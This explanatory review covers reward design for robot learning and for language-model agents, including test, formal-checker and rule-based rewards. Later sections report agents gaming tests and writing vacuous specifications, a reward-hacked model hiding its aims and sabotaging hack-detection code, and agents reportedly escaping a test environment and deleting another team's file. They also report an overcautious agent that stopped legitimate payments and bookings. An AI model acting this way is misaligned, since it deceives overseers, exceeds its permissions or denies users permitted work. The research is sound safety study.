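Papers on these methods use different language models, training algorithms and tasks, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View* introduced BIRD, the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design, in October 2026 to solve this problem. BIRD represents 14 published methods as different settings of one program. Methods that select candidates in the same way share the code for it, which removes accidental differences such as how they break ties.

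The researchers used 21 tasks to compare six of the methods: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R\*, CARD and the Reward Design Agent. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four. REvolve did best overall and came second to the Reward Design Agent on HumanoidBench. No other method consistently outperformed the rest by a clear margin. BIRD's version of REvolve ranks candidates automatically instead of using people's choices, so the comparison doesn't test the value of human feedback.

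Gains shrank in later rounds, probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and the language model mainly adjusts the weights. The rewards also didn't generally get closer to the reference reward, as measured by EPIC distance, which ignores differences in scale and potential-based shaping. On Meta-World, the distance fell significantly between the first and last rounds in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. Closeness to the reference reward did not predict a higher score either. The search can therefore find better training signals without recovering the benchmark designer's formula.

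To find out what makes a method work, the researchers switched 30 design choices on and off across three methods and nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- including the last four turns of the conversation when the language model writes a new reward
- giving it feedback in summarised form
- ranking candidates by task success
- testing the policy from the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final policy

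More elaborate ideas, such as evolving separate populations of rewards or having the language model break the task into parts, showed no clear benefit. Many of these results are too inconclusive to prove that a choice is useless. Some of the four successes could also be due to chance, because at the 95% confidence level used, testing 30 choices with no effect would still produce one or two apparent effects.

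The researchers then built their own simple method, starting from the Reward Design Agent. They tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and stopped when one had a clear lead. This version, ERA-U, adds five design choices, including having the language model describe its design before writing the code and giving the visual judge data from the simulator along with the images. A second version, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks candidates by the reference reward, or by Meta-World's success signal where there is one.

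ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second across all 21 tasks, and they kept those places when the researchers excluded the tasks used in development. ERA-S had a clear lead over REvolve, as did ERA-U over the Reward Design Agent. But an earlier method had the highest average on 7 of the 20 tasks where the methods' scores differed. All the tasks involve simulated robots or similar simple machines, and the researchers did not test whether the results depend on which language model writes the rewards.

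### High scores for the wrong behaviour

Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated task completion in each on a five-point scale. For most clips, they also rated how natural the behaviour looked, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected a robot to do the task. They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose. The table compares their completion ratings, rescaled to between 0 and 1, with the benchmark's score for the same clip. The last column gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if the ratings and scores put the clips in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

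| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (robot caring for a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two weak correlations have different causes. In Assistax, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark did. They could see the arm reach the patient and hold a plausible position, but often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the right place. The benchmark also measures contact force, which doesn't show on video. This low correlation is therefore partly due to the limits of human judgement.

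On HumanoidBench, the benchmark's reward scored policies more favorably than the raters did. The walking task rewards upright posture, forward speed and gentle use of the motors, and a robot can do well on all three without walking like a person. Of 67 learned policies, nine received more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Many of the robots flailed their limbs.

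To test whether the strange policies resulted from a flaw in the reward or from chance in reinforcement learning, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much of the reference reward as the high-scoring learned policies, so the reward itself can be exploited. Anyone can repeat this test without relying on the raters' taste.

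In the most worrying example, from Assistax, a robot has to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed the simulated patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. According to *A Bird's-Eye View*, which cites an international standard for robots working near people, this is enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to capture patients' preferences, but a method that ranks candidates by the reference reward alone would still select it.

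With only two raters, the exact correlations are uncertain. The 95% interval for Assistax runs from 0 to 0.76. The raters also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). But the finding about humanoid gaits is better supported, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings of those gaits were the lowest possible.

A visual judge can miss these problems too. *A Bird's-Eye View* compared completion ratings by Claude Opus 5 with the benchmark scores. The model's ratings were about as accurate as human ratings for low-scoring policies, but for high-scoring policies its average error was about 0.42, compared with 0.23 for people. The benchmark score is an imperfect standard, but the comparison suggests that automatic visual ranking gets less reliable as policies improve. The model also rated clips whose camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers noticed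 only when they looked at the clips.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 13 vision-language systems for detecting failed robot tasks. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Giving the judge measurements such as speed and force should help when the images don't show them. ERA-U does this, but neither it nor ERA-S produced policies that were consistently both successful and natural on Assistax and HumanoidBench.

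### Attempts to narrow the gap

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) addresses behaviour that is easier to recognise than to code. For example, a four-legged robot told to trot may pull itself along with its front legs and drag the back ones. ROOT keeps a tree of every reward it has tried, each stored with its trained policy and a video model's comments. One language model proposes a change, a second criticises the proposal and a third decides which earlier reward to revise and how. The search can therefore return to a partly successful design after a later change makes things worse.

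Three vision-language models not used in the search rated how well policies matched the instruction on seven simulated tasks. ROOT's policies averaged 4.14 out of 5, and the best competing method averaged 3.56. Sadikoglu and colleagues warn against relying on such scores alone. For example, in their table, the same three models gave a rival's trotting policy 3.94, although it scored 0.0% on a combined measure of staying upright, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, computed from the simulator.

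People also compared videos for three of the tasks, and preferred ROOT to the other methods, taken together, in 51% to 63% of the pairs where they had a preference. Since 50% would mean no difference, the advantage ranges from almost nothing to moderate. Removing the stored history and then the video comments made the results much worse on the same three tasks. But the reported spread covers repeated tests of a selected policy, not repeated searches, and Cardenoso and Caarls found that results vary widely between searches, so some of the difference could be luck.

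In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) focus on making the search more effective. Their language model proposes unfamiliar rewards, makes cautious corrections and combines good rewards, drawing in each role on a pool of the five best rewards so far. On six tasks, the system reached an average score of 2.49, compared with 1.46 for Eureka, on a scale where a sparse reward scores 0 and the human-written reward scores 1. Chang and colleagues use the benchmarks' own measures both to select and to evaluate rewards, so their results show that the search finds higher-scoring rewards, but not whether the robots behave more as people intended.

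### From simulation to physical robots

Nearly all of this work takes place in simulation, where a robot can exploit physics that a real machine doesn't have. Li and colleagues call the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on the physical robot the *sim-to-real gap*. DrEureka, a 2024 extension of Eureka meant to narrow this gap, adds an instruction to favour safe, smooth motion. It also has the language model choose ranges for physical properties such as friction, which vary during training so that the policy can cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. The developers then compare the resulting policies on the physical robot.

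Sadikoglu and colleagues ran a trotting policy from ROOT on a physical Go2, a four-legged robot, without further training. The robot kept the alternating diagonal steps of a trot. In seven or eight trials per controller, the ROOT policy had a steadier rhythm than both the manufacturer's controller and one trained on a hand-written reward, but the manufacturer's controller synchronized the diagonal legs better on average. The researchers tested only one gait, in a straight line, and did not run policies from Eureka or the other language-model methods on the robot.

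## Tests, checkers and graders as rewards for language-model agents

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that write code or operate software. The reward usually comes from a program that examines the finished work, because such an agent has no position or speed to put into a formula.

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug. It reads the bug report, opens files, edits code and runs commands until it decides it has finished. The training program then runs the project's tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, might have the agent attempt each bug eight times. If two attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success counts as (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure as about −0.6, and training makes the successful attempts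 more likely. If all eight fail, the agent has no difference in reward to learn from, which is the usual problem with sparse rewards.

### Where the number comes from

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software tasks. It classifies rewards by the *source* of the signal, its *granularity* (how much work each reward covers) and its *aggregation* (how several signals become one number). The main source is execution, which is compiling the code and running tests. The table adds formal checkers and rubrics to the sources the paper discusses.

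| Source | How it scores the work | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Runs the code on chosen inputs | Faults on inputs that no test covers |
| Formal checker | Proves that the code meets a specification on every allowed input | Requirements that the specification omits |
| Reference answer | Measures similarity to a known solution | Code that looks right but doesn't work |
| Grader | Has a trained reward model or a prompted language model judge the work | Faults that the grader doesn't recognise |
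| Rubric | Has a grader mark each item on a list, then adds up the points | Qualities that are not on the list |

Graders are useful for qualities that no test can measure, such as readability. But their judgements can change when the underlying models change, whereas a fixed test gives the same result on the same code every time, provided the code behaves consistently.

A rubric splits a vague judgement into smaller ones. For an answer to a research question, it might give 4 points for the correct conclusion and 2 each for citing a source, explaining the reasoning and having a clear layout. Adding up the points brings back the problem with weighted sums, because a wrong answer that satisfies the other three items scores 6, while a correct answer with nothing else scores 4. But separate items make a faulty grader easier to repair. If the grader keeps giving points for sources that don't exist,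 the developer can replace that item with a program that looks the sources up.

### A sum and a gate

Masud and colleagues advise designers to reward the smallest piece of work that they can judge reliably. When an agent reorganises existing code, a compiler can check each step, so rewarding each step makes sense. If designers can judge an approach only from the finished program, a score for each line would be a guess.

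A designer who wants code that is both correct and readable has to combine measures of each into one reward. Suppose t is the share of tests that a program passes and q is a grader's quality score from 0 to 1. A weighted sum might be 0.6t + 0.4q. A *gate* instead gives 0.6 + 0.4q if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

| Program | Tests passed (t) | Quality (q) | Weighted sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
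| A, correct but untidy | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| B, tidy but broken | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0 |

The sum ranks the broken program first because its quality score makes up for the failed tests. The gate ranks the working program first but makes the reward sparse. A compromise is to give failing programs 0.6t and no credit for quality. Program B then gets 0.42, and a program that fails any test always scores less than one that passes them all.

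Masud and colleagues recommend against letting a proxy score offset failed tests, but fixed weighted sums, which can allow this, are common in the papers they reviewed. One of the few exceptions is Posterior-GRPO, a 2025 method that rewards good reasoning only if the resulting code works. Liu and colleagues similarly rewarded brevity only in correct answers.

A gate does not stop a program that passes the tests by exploiting a gap in them. If a third program does this and has a quality score of 0.9, both formulas give it 0.96.

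### Specifications that verify too easily

Unlike a set of tests, a formal checker covers every input that the specification allows. The programming language Dafny has such a checker built in. A programmer writes *preconditions*, which state what must be true of a method's inputs, and *postconditions*, which state what must be true when the method finishes. Dafny then tries to prove that the postconditions hold whenever the preconditions do.

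Writing specifications takes a lot of expert time, so researchers train language models to write them for existing programs. If the reward is 1 whenever Dafny verifies the result, an empty specification earns it, because the postcondition "true" holds for any program. This is the same fault as a vacuous property in model checking, except that here training pushes the model toward it.

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model only for valid syntax and successful verification. The share of specifications that Dafny verified rose significantly, but their quality kept falling. The model left out clauses that were hard to prove and wrote trivial ones instead.

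They therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. If P stands for a precondition and Q for a postcondition, Dafny has to prove two statements:

$$P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow P_{\text{new}}, \qquad P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (Q_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow Q_{\text{ref}})$$

Two tests compare a new specification with a reference. The first requires the new specification to cover every input that the reference covers, and the second requires it to guarantee at least as much about the output for those inputs. An empty postcondition fails the second test unless the reference's postcondition is also empty. The added reward slightly lowered the share of specifications that Dafny verified but stopped their quality from falling. On 300 harder programs, Dafny verified the largest model's specifications 14.0% of the time, compared with 8.3% before reinforcement learning.

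This reward gives no extra credit for going beyond the reference, and in *Re:Form* another language model wrote the references. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that searches a list for a name. The reference guarantees only that if the method reports a match, one exists. A model trained with a *Re:Form*-style reward added a guarantee for matches in the first position. This was stronger than the reference, so it earned full marks, and the reward gave the model no incentive to cover matches further down the list.

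*SpecRL* replaces the reference with tests of the specification. The program runs the method on real inputs, and a language model proposes wrong outputs for them. For example, a method that returns the largest number in a list gives 5 for the input 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, so 100 is a wrong output. A specification that only requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list accepts 100, but adding the requirement that the result be in the list rules it out.

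The reward has four stages, and a specification that fails one earns nothing from the later ones:

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| The output contains readable Dafny code | 0.05 |
| The code compiles | 0.15 |
| Dafny verifies it | 0.30 |
| It rejects impossible outputs | 0.50 × share rejected |

Under this table alone, an empty specification would earn 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore set the total reward to zero if the specification is trivial, or if the model changes the original program or adds unproved assumptions.

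This rule may not catch a specification that is almost empty. If the list contains no negative numbers and the method returns −1 for an empty list, "the result is at least −1" is true and easy to prove. This specification could earn 0.50, more than the serious attempt, without rejecting any of the test outputs. The last stage rewards the model for improving on it, but only once the model can write stronger specifications that pass verification.

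When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for verification from a smaller model's training, its specifications rejected 29.4% of the impossible outputs instead of 22.2%. But fewer of the specifications verified than before reinforcement learning. The test set contains only wrong outputs, so a specification that rejects every output, including correct ones, would get a perfect score.

With the full reward, their largest model produced verified specifications in 10.4% of attempts on 232 unfamiliar programs, compared with about 7.8% for the *Re:Form*-style reward and 5.4% before reinforcement learning. Its specifications rejected 24.3% of impossible outputs, compared with 17.6% and 18.2% respectively. These are clear improvements, but most attempts still failed. The measure also treats the program as correct, so if the program has a bug, the ideal specification under this reward describes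 the buggy behaviour exactly.

The same weakness appears when the model writes the program and someone else supplies the specification. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models on this task and raised the verified reward from 2.2% to 58.1%, but later found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions. Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work after seeing the checker's messages. The pass rate on the remaining tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This gain is smaller but more likely to reflect real programming ability.

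### Rules that refuse legitimate actions

A checker can also be too strict. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, trained agents to follow written security policies. The agents handled simulated banking, travel and office tasks while an attacker hid instructions in the text they read. A program built from each policy checked every action that could cause harm. For example, one rule forbids payments to anyone whom the user has not named and who does not appear in the account history. The reward for a run is

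$$r = u - \lambda v$$

where u is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if not, v is the number of actions the rules would refuse, and λ is the penalty for each.

Instead of maximising this formula directly, Yu trained the model to prefer successful runs without violations over runs with violations, which were cut off just after the first forbidden action. On new tasks, the share of runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and the share of successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. When the bad examples were instead failed runs without violations, 31.9% of runs still broke a rule, so most of the improvement came from using the rules to pick out forbidden actions.

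The checker applied its rules exactly as written in every case, but some of the rules were wrong. Of 570 successful training runs, 71 contained an action that the checker rejected. In 26 of those 71, the rejected action was the one the user had asked for. For instance, a rule that requires the user to name the recipient would block a bill payment if the recipient's name appeared only on the bill.

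These 26 runs were not used as bad examples, because Yu's method compares each bad run with a good run on the same task and those tasks had no good runs, but they were also missing from the good examples. In the banking tasks, the agent saw no approved example of sending money, and after training its permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs.

This caution went beyond wrong refusals. The agent also stopped creating calendar entries in the travel tasks, even though Yu's training runs included 25 legitimate ones. Its success on travel tasks that required it to change something fell from 64.3% to 0%. The drop was measured on only two tasks, each repeated with several attacks, but it shows how an agent can comply with a rule by avoiding a whole type of action.

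In a separate test on airline customer service, an agent trained to avoid violating a hand-written set of rules made no changes to any booking in 60 conversations. It committed no violations and still passed 31.7% of the tasks, presumably those where the right response was to leave the booking alone. A developer who looked only at the violation rate would not see that the agent had failed the other tasks.

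Yu recommends a check that needs no training. The developer runs the untrained agent, applies the rules to its recorded actions and looks for actions that the task requires but the rules disallow. In these experiments, the check found such actions in five tasks, under three different rules. Yu had trained the agents without changing the rules.

### When cheating in training spreads

Agents can learn to exploit tests as well as satisfy them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracks a model's true reward alongside the one used in training. Cheating began when the true reward levelled off in two of the models and when it dropped in two others. The models also cheated on unrelated programming problems, though less often on harder ones, where cheating successfully is more difficult. The timing supports Masud and colleagues' recommendation that developers watch for the point where reward and accuracy diverge.

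Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether learning to cheat changes a model's behaviour more widely (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). They started with a pretrained model and described ways to cheat on coding tasks in either extra training documents or its prompt. They then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

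At about the same time as the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about hiding its real aims behind a cooperative answer. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts improved the model's behaviour in chats, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent.

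Three measures reduced the wider misbehaviour. The first was to stop the model from cheating, for example by closing the loopholes. The second was to use more varied situations in safety training. The third, *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated almost every time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

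The success of inoculation prompting suggests that what a model learns from a reward for cheating depends partly on whether its instructions allow cheating. The reward also strengthens a general willingness to break rules if the instructions forbid cheating, but it need not do so if they allow it. Inoculation prompting does not repair the reward function, however, and the resulting model is still a poor programmer if it cheats on real work.

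This is evidence for the kind of generalisation Byrnes predicted, in which small violations lead to larger ones. The experiment shows that this can happen with realistic coding tasks, but not how often it happens in normal training, because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and told the model about the cheats in advance.

Findings from 2026 on how far the effect spreads are mixed. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* finds that learned exploits transfer to other tasks in "structured but limited ways". They can also pass to another model trained on the first model's outputs. Some of the exploits left ordinary performance scores unchanged or improved them, so a developer would not have detected those exploits from the scores.

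Teaching a model good values first does not reliably prevent cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models that went through *character training*, which teaches a model to follow written values, and then learned from coding tasks with exploitable rewards. They still learned to cheat, as measured on problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating.

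OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a model that adjusts its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. The model may pursue a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found in joint work with OpenAI that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking during training. Turner did not expect training to produce agents that want reward by default, so this result counts against applying his argument to current language models without further evidence.

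In August 2026 Anthropic released a follow-up, which its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls early research into how misalignment arises. According to InternetUA's news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the follow-up again found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

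### How often current agents cheat

Cheating also occurs outside experiments designed to produce it. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a security evaluation.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared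 storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

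Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest rates. But the rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the developer alone is a poor predictor of a model's rate.

The rates also depend on what counts as cheating and how the evaluators detect it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counts as cheating any action that goes outside a task's scope or that the task's rules explicitly prohibit. A language model reads the records of each run to find such actions, and the institute treats its results as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants detectable opportunities to cheat in each task, so that a program can tell when an agent uses one. The program reliably detects the use of planted opportunities, but an agent may also find others.

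Gray Swan's figures measure behaviour and do not show which training rewards caused it. Two models can differ in the tests and graders used to train them, their safety training and their general ability, and any of these could change how often they cheat. A low cheating rate might come from better rewards or from later training that discouraged cheating. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train copies of one model with different rewards, keep everything else the same and run the same scenarios on each copy.
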